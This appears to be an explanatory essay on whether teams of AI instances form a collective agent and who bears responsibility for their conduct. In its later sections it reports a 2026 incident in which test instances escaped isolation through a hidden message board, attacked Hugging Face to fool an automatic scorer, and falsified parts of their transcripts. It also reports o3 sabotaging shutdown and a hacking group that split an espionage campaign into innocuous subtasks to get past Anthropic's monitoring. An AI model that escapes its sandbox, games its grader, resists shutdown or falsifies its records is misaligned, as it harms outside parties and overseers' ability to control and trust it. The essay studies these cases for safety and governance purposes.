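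The one-agent model still matches the system's behaviour when the actions, the rooms or the rewards change, but it can fail when the critic changes. If someone replaced the critic with one that always favoured left, the model would still predict that the actor follows the reward, and it would often be wrong.

### When the members cannot add up to an agent

A goal that assigns the same value to every outcome fits any behaviour, since every policy is then a best response. To exclude such cases, Jørgensen and colleagues define a non-trivial agent as one that responds rationally to its goal and whose policy differs between at least two sets of circumstances. Their Proposition 16 states that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent in the simpler model if three assumptions hold:

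- The simpler model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one.
- Summarising what the group observes loses no information, so different observations in the detailed model remain different in the simple one.
- Each member whose actions make up the group's decision has a fixed policy, which stays the same however the other mechanisms change.

The proof supposes that no member changes how it responds to what it observes. The probability of each combination of actions, given the members' observations, is then the same in all circumstances. Because the summary keeps the observations distinct, the same is true of the group's action given the group's observation. By the consistency condition, the group's policy in the simple model is therefore fixed too. For example, a chain of vending machines with fixed prices cannot react as a chain to a rise in costs. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that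 results of this kind could help with debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other, because the method fails if the debaters collude.

What the proposition implies for language models depends on what counts as a policy. An instance's weights are fixed, so its way of responding to any given context is fixed too. If the whole context counts as an observation, no instance ever changes its policy, and the proposition rules out non-trivial agency for every team (a single instance fails the definition as well). Kenton and colleagues accept a similar conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which they say are agents only when taken together with their training. But they also describe a mouse that learns over many trials where the cheese usually is, and they count the resulting habit as its policy. We could likewise count what an instance has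 learned from notes and earlier attempts as part of its policy, and only the latest input as its observation. A useful test of AI teams needs this second reading, and it has to give the instances time to find out about a change before measuring their response.

### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also tried the approach in a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens. Each country sets a pollution level q, and Q is the world total. A citizen's payoff is aq − bq² − dQ², so citizens benefit from some pollution at home and suffer from the total. The values of a, b and d vary among citizens. They then lowered the value of a for many citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated what the countries would do under three voting rules.

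Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting in their interest, and the country picks the level with the highest total payoff. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. Under the last rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides. In the simpler model, each country is one agent with a payoff of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how to convert changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. The table shows its errors on 500 new examples. The baseline is the prediction that pollution does not change.

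| How each country decides | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random citizen | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The result for the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule was certain in advance, because the sum of many payoffs of the form aq − bq² − dQ² has the same form. A country that maximises the sum therefore behaves exactly like one very large citizen. The remaining error comes from the network's training.

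The result for median voting is weaker evidence than it looks because the translation has so much freedom. With A, B and D as a country's own versions of a, b and d, the one-agent model implies that q = α/2 − δQ, where α = A/B and δ = D/B. Setting each country's α to 2(q + δQ) makes the formula return whatever levels the countries chose. So for any rule whose outcome depends only on the citizens' preferences, some translation predicts perfectly, whether or not the countries behave like agents. The network could come close to that translation because it set each country's α using the changes in all five countries. Letting each country's α depend only on its own citizens would be a harder test, since the model, rather than the translation, would have to predict how one country reacts to another.

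When a random citizen decides for each country, the country still has a coherent goal each time, which is that citizen's goal. The model fails because nobody can tell in advance whose goal it will be. A country with a permanent dictator would pass easily, since the dictator's payoff already has the form the model assumes. So a high score does not show that a group is more than its leader.

### Synergy between instances

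Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, uses information theory to distinguish an integrated group from a mere collection. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when two switches are in different positions. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help us predict whether the lamp is on, but knowing both positions lets us determine it. Information that several parts provide only jointly is called synergy. If the switches always moved together and either position alone revealed whether the lamp was on, their information would be redundant. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that we should call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about the outcome. They point out that cloned or perfectly synchronised parts can provide only redundant information, so measuring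 synergy, unlike measuring agreement, would not lead us to mistake identical copies for an organised group.

One of Riedl's measures is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here Vₜ is the state of the whole group in round t, Xₖ,ₜ is what member k does in that round, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive S means that the group's current state predicts its next state better than the sum of the members' separate contributions does. Redundancy lowers S, so S can be negative even in a group that has synergy. Riedl therefore also measured how much each pair of members jointly revealed about the pair's next moves that neither member revealed alone.

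In each group, ten instances of GPT-4.1 played a guessing game. Each instance named a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The instances exchanged no messages, did not know the group's size, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Guessing the same number fails for most targets, because ten equal guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so the total swings back and forth past the target. Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first gave only the game's instructions, the second added an invented character for each instance, and the third added both a character and advice to consider what the others might guess.

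The groups succeeded about equally often with all three prompts. When the groups with each prompt were pooled, S was positive, but only about 3.5% of individual groups had scores significant at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance. The pairwise measure was significant in 32% of groups overall, 44% of those given only characters and 18% of those advised to consider the others. With that advice, three members' guesses together helped predict the group's next error, while with the other prompts they contained almost no information about it. But the trios' guesses contained no more information than those of their best pair, so the members were probably responding to the common feedback in the same way. In a stricter check against simulated players who guess mechanically, only the groups given this advice showed synergy. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups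 with more of both did better.

Riedl found similar patterns in Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, which solved 51% to 75% of their games, depending on the prompt. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B solved at most 14%. Many Qwen3 instances reasoned in circles about what the others might be doing, so Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

These results show that a few words in a prompt can change how strongly instances depend on one another, even when the instances exchange no messages. The results are weaker evidence about agency. Riedl notes that synergy also arises in very simple systems, such as the spread of a contagion, which has no goal. Conversely, soldiers who march in step to capture a bridge behave in highly redundant ways but still pursue a goal together.

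### Testing the four arrangements

To apply these methods to AI instances, a researcher would choose a candidate goal, predict how a single agent with that goal would respond to a change, and compare the result with a model in which each instance acts separately.

| Arrangement | What to change | What one agent would do | What would count against agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected instances | The number of users who want a table at a restaurant | Spread the users over more restaurants | The same recommendations for ten users and for a thousand |
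| Voting ensemble | The harm from missing a disease | Treat at a lower probability, in line with its other judgments | Votes to treat a disease that the ensemble judges absent |
| Peer team | What customers are willing to pay | Charge whatever maximises the sellers' total profit | A price that follows only the sellers' costs |
| Led team | One helper's evidence about a shared assumption | Revise every part of the plan that relies on it | A finished assignment and an unchanged plan |

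The test needs a change that similar but separate instances would handle badly. If the developer rewrites the instructions of all thousand unconnected instances, they will all change together and look like one agent. The restaurant test is better because a good result requires different instances to do different things. But the instances might pass it without exchanging any information. If each has been told that 999 copies are answering the same question and that the restaurant has forty seats, each might pick a restaurant at random, and the users would spread out. The researcher could then close one restaurant and let only one instance find out. If the instances are one agent, they should all stop recommending that restaurant.

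For a voting ensemble, a change in the stakes is an easy test to pass, because each voter may adjust separately and the majority will follow. Linked questions are a harder test, because majority voting on them can produce judgments that no single agent could act on (the discursive dilemma). An ensemble that adopted the answer of one randomly chosen voter would be hard to predict whenever its voters disagreed, like the countries with a random dictator.

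Anthropic's pricing game is a good way to test whether a team of peers is one agent. Competing sellers would keep the price at cost, while a single owner of all the shops would charge more when customers became willing to pay more. But separate sellers who silently match one another's prices may also charge more, so a better test is to make one shop much cheaper to supply. A single owner would shift sales to that shop, but sellers who each want their own profit have reason to resist, and even an explicit cartel might fail to make the shift.

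In a team with a lead, the researcher can also vary how the team is organised. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reports that safety goals for the whole system are neglected when instances keep to their own tasks, and that reviews and group chats do not reliably solve the problem. It proposes making instances aware of those goals and giving them authority to pursue them. One could therefore run the same team with and without this awareness, and with and without this authority, and see when a helper's discovery changes the plan. To test whether the agent is the team or only its lead, the researcher could instruct the lead to accept a result that the team's own checks reject. If every instance goes along with the lead, the one-agent model may still predict the team's behaviour well, but the agent is probably the lead.

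### Does some goal always fit?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every system that produces outputs can be interpreted as goal-directed. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as aiming for that temperature, and a rock as aiming to roll downhill. Jørgensen and colleagues concede that if any goal is allowed, anything can count as an agent. Their definition of a non-trivial agent excludes things that never change their policy, but it still allows goals invented afterwards to fit whatever happened.

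*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) answers the objection by giving each goal a score for how much better than chance it predicts a system's behaviour. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the goal of getting cheese scores 0.19, on a scale from 0 for random movement to 0.69 for a mouse that always finds the cheese. A goal scores 0 if it values every outcome equally or if the system cannot affect it. The measure doesn't distinguish pursuit from avoidance, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69.

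Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reply that many goals predict the same behaviour. The mouse might want cheese, this particular piece of cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. Similarly, an AI consultancy that recommends exploitative loans might be pursuing the bank's profit or only the client's approval. Having the client ask for less profit would distinguish these two goals, but finer distinctions would always remain. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the calculations quickly become impractical when several agents influence one another. They conclude that these measures show only how well a model fits a system. Jørgensen and colleagues can accept this, since they define collective agency by such a fit. To meet the objection, however, researchers need to settle on the goal before the experiment and count only predictions about changes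 they did not use to choose it.

### Is prediction enough?

Someone who thinks intentions involve more than predictable behaviour will say the silent sellers could pass every test without intending anything together. Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim that rational, goal-driven behaviour is all there is to agency. An interpretationist would go further and say that passing the tests is enough for agency.

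Representationalists want evidence about what goes on inside the group, which is easier to get from AI teams than from most human ones. In an actor-critic system, the critic's estimates work much like beliefs about the results of each action. If we alter them while leaving the world alone, the actor behaves as though the altered estimates were true. A researcher could likewise put a false entry in a team's shared record, for instance that a needed lemma is already proved, and see whether the instances stop trying to prove it and build on it instead. If they do, the record represents the state of the project and guides what the team does, which comes closer to meeting List's conditions for agency than a successful forecast does. It wouldn't satisfy Pauer-Studer, who also requires an agent to reflect on its reasons.

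### Choosing the level of description

The answer can also depend on how the researcher translates between the two models. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if translations can be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild assumptions any neural network implements any algorithm. They also perfectly matched an algorithm for a language task to networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that philosophers had expected stricter causal requirements to prevent such trivial results. Restricting translations to simple ones, such as linear functions, avoids the problem. Jørgensen and colleagues set no general limit on translations and leave it to the particular case, which is how median voting could pass so easily. For a software team, a sensible translation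 would be fixed in advance and would treat the changes that enter the shared code as the team's actions.

Abel and colleagues argue that agency is always relative to a frame, which includes a choice of boundary, of what counts as a goal and of what counts as adapting. Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which we may treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Riedl and Rosas make a similar point about synergy, because the theory does not specify what the parts are, which outcome matters or over what period to measure synergy. But a result that depends on the frame need not be arbitrary. A passenger's speed relative to the train differs from their speed relative to the ground, and both speeds are facts. Researchers can repeat a test with several frames, as Riedl did with different measures of the group's state, and prefer the one that predicts best.

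Where we draw the boundary also matters when the system that adapts is larger than the team. Kenton and colleagues observe that an existing thermostat would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room, but that its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Similarly, the Fermat instances' early failures ended only when Anthropic's staff moved them to Prove2Me. The collection adapted, by changing its own organisation, only if we count the staff as part of it.

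## Who is responsible for what the collection does?

When a delivery van hits a cyclist, the driver may be to blame, an insurer may pay, and the company may have to change its schedules. The same questions arise when a team of AI instances causes harm, but more parties could be responsible: the team as a whole, its individual instances, the developer that trained the model, and the user who set the team to work. Evidence that a team adapts like a single agent doesn't settle who is responsible, since a fox also adapts and people don't blame it for killing chickens.

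### Conditions for responsibility

In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit hold that an agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice under three conditions:

- The choice is morally significant, so the agent could do something right or wrong.
- The agent can judge its options in moral terms and has access to the evidence it needs.
- The agent has control over which option it takes.

A dog that knocks over a child fails the second condition, and a driver whose brakes give out without warning fails the third. In his 2021 paper on group agency and AI, List splits the second condition into "moral agency", the ability to make moral judgements and respond to them, and "knowledge", access to the relevant information. An AI instance may reason well about right and wrong but have no information about what the rest of its team is doing.

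A group can meet these conditions through its procedures. Many companies have compliance departments and ethics committees that let the company judge a plan and act on its judgment. Pettit calls an entity "conversable" if others can challenge its conduct with reasons and get reasons back. List argues that what matters is whether the company itself responds to reasons, however its organisation brings this about. This is his reply to the objection that a company is conversable only because its employees are.

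Individual instances of recent models seem able to take part in such an exchange. In the study of AI consultancies, a single instance refused to help a bank target vulnerable borrowers and proposed alternatives. List counts training on examples of moral decisions as one of two ways to engineer moral agency, so on this view the refusal could reflect moral agency even if the instance was only following its training. The other way is to program explicit rules, which are easier to verify in advance, but nobody has managed to reduce morality to a list of rules.

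### Responsibility in the four arrangements

| Arrangement | The collection | Its instances | The developer | The user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected instances | Makes no choice | Each answers at most for its own conversation | Can see patterns across conversations and retrain the model | Decides whether to rely on the answer |
| Voting ensemble | Produces a verdict but cannot judge or explain it | Control their own votes, but often not the result | Answers for errors that the voters share | Chooses the voting rule and acts on the verdict |
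| Peer team | Can judge only if members' objections can change its plans | Can object or withdraw | Sets the limits and monitors the team | Sets the task |
| Led team | May have no judgement apart from the lead's | The lead usually has more information than the helpers | Sets the limits and monitors the team | Sets the goal and may conceal its purpose |

Suppose a model has learned an outdated maximum dose for a painkiller, and a thousand unconnected instances pass it on to their users. Each instance could perhaps have looked up the dose, but none can see that the others are making the same mistake. The developer bears most of the responsibility for the pattern because it can collect complaints and correct the model.

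Responsibility is hard to assign in a voting ensemble because a single instance may have no control over the result. If nine of a clinic's eleven instances vote for the wrong diagnosis, none of them could have changed the result alone. Jurors are often in the same position, but they know they are deciding a case together and can discuss it. An instance may not be told that there is a vote, and the rule that counts the votes can't judge anything. The clinic chose the rule and treated the patient, so it bears the most responsibility.

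A peer team can in principle judge what it is doing, because one member can raise an objection and the others can act on it. In the lending task, however, some members objected and the rest left them out of later emails. The team had the information, but its procedures did not require anyone to respond to it. A badly organised team lacks the capacity to judge, so it seems less blameworthy than a well-organised one that makes the same mistake, which is an awkward result. List and Pettit partly answer this with what they call a developmental rationale. Holding a group responsible before it fully qualifies may push it to acquire the capacities it lacks, much as parents hold children responsible to help them become responsible.

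A team with a leader can divide a wrong into parts that look innocent. Anderson describes a hacking group, known as GTG-1002, that used Claude for an espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025. One instance broke the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, and others carried them out. The instances that carried out the subtasks controlled what they did but lacked the information to judge it, while the hackers met all three conditions for responsibility. Anthropic also had control, but its monitoring did not detect the campaign from the separate subtasks.

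### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a harder case because no human asked for it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it happened in July 2026 during internal tests of the models' hacking skills. The instances, most running an unreleased research model, were supposed to work in isolation, but on their hidden message board they shared ways to reach the internet and break into outside systems.

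OpenAI allowed two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 instances exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Because of a mistake in the test, most had received impossible tasks. They attacked Hugging Face to find clues about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many already had answers that would have passed, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this.

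The collection began as unconnected instances. One that was stuck left a request for help, others found the request, and they became a team of peers that divided up the work and called itself a "swarm" or "collective". Later it resembled a team with a leader. A single instance sent about a tenth of all assignments, and of 30 runs that METR picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to that instance. Some instances risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

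Many of the instances could judge what they were doing. METR found that they joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI describes one that paused because it thought the action would do unauthorised harm to a real company. When another instance posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first carried on as though someone with authority had approved. Others refused. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical", and some took destructive steps to stop a transfer of private data.

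These differences suggest that the instances had some control, since others in much the same position chose differently. But OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. People's conduct depends on circumstances too, and a court may treat pressure as a reason for leniency. Here OpenAI created the circumstances, so to the extent that they excuse the instances, the company bears more of the responsibility.

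Some instances excused their conduct by saying that their peers were doing the same. Anthropic rejects this excuse in its constitution for Claude, the document that describes how it wants the model to behave. According to the constitution, an instance remains responsible for its own conduct when it is part of a larger system. If the agents around it, including its own copies, begin to do something harmful, it should not go along with them, and it should tell a human where it can. This is an aim and not evidence of how Claude behaves. By this standard, the instances that left the message board did better than those that waited for "GO", but they could also have reported what they saw.

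It is less clear whether the swarm itself was responsible. It had conventions for holding, vetoing and stopping an action. One instance proposed emailing the real owner of a dataset to ask for access, raised an ethical concern, and asked the others to consent or veto. The reply rejected the plan. That looks like a group judging its options. But some members ignored requests to pause, and no member seems to have put the attack as a whole to a vote. The swarm could judge some of its tactics but hardly its aim, so it only partly met the second and third conditions.

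OpenAI was both developer and user, and it met the conditions much more fully. An internal team had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on 27 June, and those on call decided that the test could continue. When security work cleared the message board in early July, the leaders of that work still did not know the board existed. The tests resumed without the monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere. The company later concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

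### Responsibility gaps

None of the staff in this story planned an attack, and each may have made only a small mistake. If only individuals can bear responsibility, their shares may add up to less than the harm seems to call for. Philosophers call this shortfall a responsibility gap. List adopts Johannes Himmelreich's definition, under which a gap exists when an agent that we don't treat as responsible does something that a human would be responsible for doing, and nobody else is fully responsible for it.

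List's main example, which comes from Pettit, is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. Pettit and List would hold the company itself responsible. The same reasoning works for the Hugging Face case. OpenAI as a company had the warnings and the power to stop the tests, even if no single employee combined the two, so we can explain who was responsible without blaming the swarm.

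A responsibility gap could still open if a developer took every reasonable precaution and its instances did harm anyway. List argues that people are not always responsible for an AI system's conduct just because people made it. In his view, a person answers for that conduct only to the extent that they knowingly operated the system, authorised its use or designed it, and even then their share may not cover the whole harm. Similarly, parents shape who their children become but normally don't answer for what those children do as adults.

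Avoiding a responsibility gap is not enough reason to blame a machine. When a hurricane does enormous damage and nobody is responsible, that doesn't make the hurricane responsible. List therefore proposes preventing such gaps from arising. Regulators should allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings, such as medicine, finance and war, only if the systems are fit to bear responsibility themselves or their legal representatives take on all of it. Assets or insurance would have to back that responsibility. Where engineers can't build a moral agent but society still wants the system, List suggests strict liability, which makes owners or operators pay for harm even if they did nothing wrong. Otherwise, a company could delegate risky decisions to an algorithm and then blame it for the harm.

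*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply in *Philosophy & Technology*, criticises both options. Requiring moral agency could keep useful systems off the market. Doctors often misdiagnose patients, and a program that did so less often would save lives even if it had no moral capacities. A regulator could test it and withdraw it if it became dangerous. The paper also argues that strict liability assigns too much responsibility. The argument for a responsibility gap assumes that the developer and operator are not fully responsible, but strict liability treats them as if they were. Their liability could also be enormous, because an AI-directed military strike can do far more harm than a batch of bad food.

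The critic also doubts the comparison with companies. Directors control their company and agreed to answer for it when they took the job. Nobody has that relationship with an AI tool that keeps changing after its sale. Making the developer's company pay would just be applying the ordinary rules for companies. No-fault insurance could compensate victims without blaming someone who did not deserve it.

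The objection to List's first option is convincing for tools like the diagnostic program, whose behaviour a regulator can test in advance. It is weaker for teams that can reorganise themselves, as the instances at OpenAI did, because testing single instances is a poor guide to what the team will do. The objection to strict liability depends on treating it as a form of blame, but we can make someone pay because they profit from a risk and are best placed to reduce it. No-fault insurance compensates victims but gives developers less reason to be careful unless riskier ones pay higher premiums. The critic's point about control fits some cases better than others, because a company can stop every instance of a model that runs only on its own machines, but not copies that others run from published weights.

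### Does responsibility require consciousness?

Many people think it makes no sense to blame something that cannot feel guilt. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) reports a version of this view about intentions. Velasquez treats a company's intentions as figurative, like a lawn's thirst, because only individual people have conscious minds in which intentions can reside. If so, a team of instances could intend to do wrong only if something in it were conscious.

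List does not make consciousness a condition of responsibility. In his view, moral judgement and control are functions that an outsider can study, whereas consciousness is a matter of what it is like to be something. He needs to separate the two because he thinks that group agents can be responsible but are not conscious. His argument that they are not conscious relies on an empirical premise, drawn mainly from integrated information theory, that consciousness occurs only in systems that combine information very tightly, with massive internal feedback of the kind found in a mammal's cortex. A company's staff communicate through meetings and documents, which combine information far less tightly.

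List allows that a collective like the one in a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block might conceivably be an exception and be conscious. In the thought experiment, billions of people each imitate one neuron, and communication links connect them like neurons in a brain. Existing teams of instances don't resemble this collective, because their members exchange comparatively short messages while far more information flows inside each instance. By List's premise, a team is therefore a weaker candidate for consciousness than any one of its members. But the premise belongs to one contested theory, and List says it is not a conceptual truth.

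List thinks consciousness matters for rights rather than for responsibility. In his view, an entity cannot have rights for its own sake unless it is conscious or at least has the potential to be. A university may own buildings and sign contracts because this serves people, and an AI system could have legal rights for the same reason. So there could be agents that we can blame but have no duty to protect for their own sake.

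The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom List quotes, draws the opposite conclusion about autonomous weapons. He argues that nobody can hold a machine responsible because nobody can punish it. This is persuasive if punishment has to hurt. But companies often change their conduct when a court fines them, even though they don't suffer. Holding an unconscious agent responsible can therefore still deter it, reform it or make it compensate its victims, though it can't satisfy a victim who wants the wrongdoer to feel what it did.

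### Members that no longer exist

All of these purposes require something that lasts long enough to respond. Many of the instances that attacked Hugging Face stopped running on 12 July, and OpenAI did not connect its own investigation to the attack until 20 July. By then, nobody could ask them for their reasons. Investigators had to rely on transcripts, and METR found that instances had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it checked. List supports an "ethical black box" for AI systems, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, but it would be of limited use if the instances it recorded could edit it.

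OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights. This prevents new instances from running, including any that would have behaved like the ones that refused. METR reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of instances of several models in the tests, so most never joined the message board. If the agent is the instance, the quarantine misses every offender and affects instances that did nothing. If the agent is the model, or a persona that all its instances share, the quarantine reaches the right target. A precaution doesn't require a guilty party, though, just as a manufacturer can recall a car without punishing it.

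Deterrence, however, depends on whom the law punishes. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) illustrate this in *How to Count AIs* with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If both are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna may confess to everything and leave Betty free to pursue their plans. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

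It is unclear which twins the instances of a model resemble. In experiments by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged attempts to shut it down in 79 of 100 early trials. Models that resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend a kind of self-interested concern to their copies. If so, a threat to the weights might influence an instance that is about to end anyway. But the researchers also told the models, in the same sentence, that they would never run again, which could have raised the apparent stakes for other reasons.

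### Companies run by AI

The twins illustrate a larger legal problem. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 whose owner accepts Claude's offer to speed up the internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on GPT-7 and sends out a group of cheap open-source models, while the household's Alexa coordinates. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's. The open-source instances no longer exist, the other systems say they followed instructions, and nobody accepts responsibility for the instance that approved the route.

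The law needs two kinds of identity to assign responsibility. Thin identity connects each action to a human, as banks must connect transactions to identifiable customers. Thick identity sorts the instances into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever made the decision. Arbel and colleagues think thin identity is not enough, because a careful user may be unable to predict what an AI agent will do. Similarly, if a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, the law would not hold only Wal-Mart liable, since the company might have had no way of foreseeing it.

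Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. A public register would list its owners, which solves the problem of thin identity. The owners would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, and only acts bearing the certificate would count as the corporation's. The manager could delegate narrow powers, for example letting one instance read emails and another approve purchases of up to $100.

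Thick identity would develop from the corporation's need for money and computing power. A manager that shared control with instances pursuing other goals would risk losing these resources, so it would have reason to choose its subordinates carefully and keep them within the law. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt, and over time the survivors would tend to behave like single agents with stable goals. Fines would influence them as they influence other companies, and regulators would not first have to decide whether seventeen copies are one agent or seventeen.

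Arbel and colleagues argue that penalties can work on an AI without desires or fears, as long as it pursues goals and takes costs into account. A hostile AI could behave well until it had gathered enough resources to do harm, but they reply that it would look for resources anyway, and that an A-corp's assets are easier to monitor and confiscate than hidden ones. To the objection that A-corps would concentrate wealth in AI hands, they reply that the gains might otherwise go to a few AI companies, and that the state can tax A-corps. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki wants to ban algorithms from running businesses because he thinks such businesses would mostly be useful for crime.

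A more serious difficulty arises when copies with the same goals run separate A-corps. Arbel and colleagues say their scheme works whether or not instances care about their copies, provided the copies are in the same A-corp. But two A-corps run by such copies could act like the twins who don't mind which of them succeeds. One could break the law and go bankrupt while the other kept the profits. Rules on fraudulent transfers would catch some of this, but not a case where the first helped the second without transferring assets to it.

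The scheme is also better suited to commerce than to break-ins. Arbel and colleagues would require AI agents to carry certificates for significant transactions, and businesses to check them. The instances that attacked Hugging Face were not transacting with anyone, and they had no assets to confiscate. Thin identity was not a problem in that case, since OpenAI ran the tests.

### What the law can reach

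The law doesn't have to settle whether an AI system is a moral agent before giving it duties. Fourie separates moral agency, which depends on an agent's own intentions, from legal agency, the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. Legal agency also differs from legal personhood, which is only the status of being able to have rights and duties. For example, a newborn baby is a legal person but cannot sign a contract.

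Fourie's typology also asks whether an agent is an individual or a collective and whether it is human or not, which gives eight kinds of agent:

| | Moral agency | Legal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Individual human | Conventional | Conventional |
| Human collective, such as a nation | Contested | Contested |
| Individual non-human, such as an animal or an AI system | Controversial | Controversial |
| Non-human collective, such as a corporation | Contested | Conventional |

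Fourie discusses AI systems as individuals. A team of instances seems to belong in the last row, with corporations, but it does not gain legal agency merely because the instances work together. Corporations have legal agency because the law grants it to those that register. The typology is most useful for showing that legislators could grant a team legal agency, as they would under the A-corp proposal, without first deciding whether it can do moral wrong.

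In 2017 the European Parliament recommended exploring a legal status of "electronic persons" that would make the most sophisticated robots liable for damage they caused. The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines. List answers that a robot's legal personhood need not excuse its maker, just as a company's does not excuse its directors. This is true in principle, but if the robot itself were liable and had little money, its victims could still go uncompensated.

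Recent rules apply to developers. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI companies to assess the risk that a model will evade its developer's or user's control. As Arbel and colleagues point out, the law does not specify how to attribute an evasion when a system consists of millions of instances.

The European Union's AI Act also applies to companies. In October 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic about tests in which Claude had reached the internet and attacked three organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. As of 6 December, the Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission can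 fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Legal experts doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk. If the experts are right, the Act will leave a different kind of responsibility gap from List's. OpenAI had enough knowledge and control to be responsible for what its instances did, but the Act would not apply to it.
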